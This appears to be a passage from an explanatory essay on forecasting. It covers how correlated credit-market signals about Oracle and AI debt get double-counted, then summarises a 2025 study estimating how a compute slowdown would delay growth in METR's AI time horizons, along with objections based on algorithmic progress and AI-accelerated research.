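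Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. If a slowdown has a 20% chance, its odds are 1 to 4. A signal that appears in 70% of slowdowns and 35% of other cases doubles those odds to 2 to 4. If three more signals with the same rates appeared and the forecaster treated all four as independent, the odds would double each time and the probability would reach 80%, even if all four signals reflected the same evidence.

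| Signals treated as independent | Odds of a slowdown | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Two | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| Three | 8 to 4 | 67% |
| Four | 16 to 4 | 80% |

In practice, Oracle's default insurance, Oracle's bond yields, an index of AI bonds and the price of Project Jupiter's loan can all move on the same news about Oracle. Once one moves, the others probably will too, whether or not a slowdown is coming. Suppose that after the first signal, the second follows 90% of the time when there will be a slowdown and 80% of the time when there won't. The second signal then multiplies the odds of a slowdown by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 33% to 36%, not to 50%.

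When signals overlap this much, the absence of the second signal is more informative than its presence. If it does not follow, the odds halve (0.1/0.2) and the probability falls back to 20%. A forecaster should group signals by borrower and cause, count each group about once, and look for evidence from a different source, such as cleared land in satellite images.

### From slower compute growth to later capabilities

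*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay progress in AI capabilities. It measures progress using the time horizon developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes with 50% reliability. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

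Their model says that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, so that better algorithms work like extra compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E, and new ideas may get harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithms then grow at a rate proportional to the growth of E. If C and E stay in proportion, the result is

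growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of (C + E)

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, and λ/β is how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the multiplier must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

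Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under that forecast, agents would handle one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach that milestone seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after compute growth slows.

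To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a line with a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. It explained 95% after they corrected for some models having too little training data for their size. The gains leveled off a little among the largest models. Allowing for that made the forecast delays much longer, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. As they acknowledge, two families of models are weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

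The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew at nearly the same rate as the company's research and training compute, so 15% less compute would mean a time horizon about 15% shorter. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, that is a delay of about 1.6 months, and a 30% loss of compute would cause a delay of about 3.6 months. A lasting slowdown in compute growth would cause a much longer delay. Going from one-day to one-month tasks takes about 4.4 doublings, or 31 months at the past pace, but it would take 61 months if compute growth permanently halved.

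The main objection is that algorithms may keep improving without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, although their interval runs from about 2 to 37. If training compute has been growing fivefold a year and its growth rate halves while algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 28% instead of 50%. Going from one-day to one-month tasks then takes 43 months, a delay of 12 months instead of about 30.

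Their model assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiments, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without additional hardware. In an appendix they add human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, and find that halving compute growth would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%. That result depends on the number of researchers growing only 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, the effective number could grow much faster. Anthropic wrote in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, so the 1.6-fold assumption already looks doubtful. Bengio and colleagues consider a sharp acceleration before 2030 plausible, along with a slowdown and a continuation of the trend.

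But AI researchers also need chips, so a lab that relies on them has to divide its compute among training runs, experiments, customers and the agents that design the experiments. A credit squeeze would then slow algorithmic progress by limiting both AI researchers and experiments, which would bring the delay closer to Whitfill and colleagues' original estimate.
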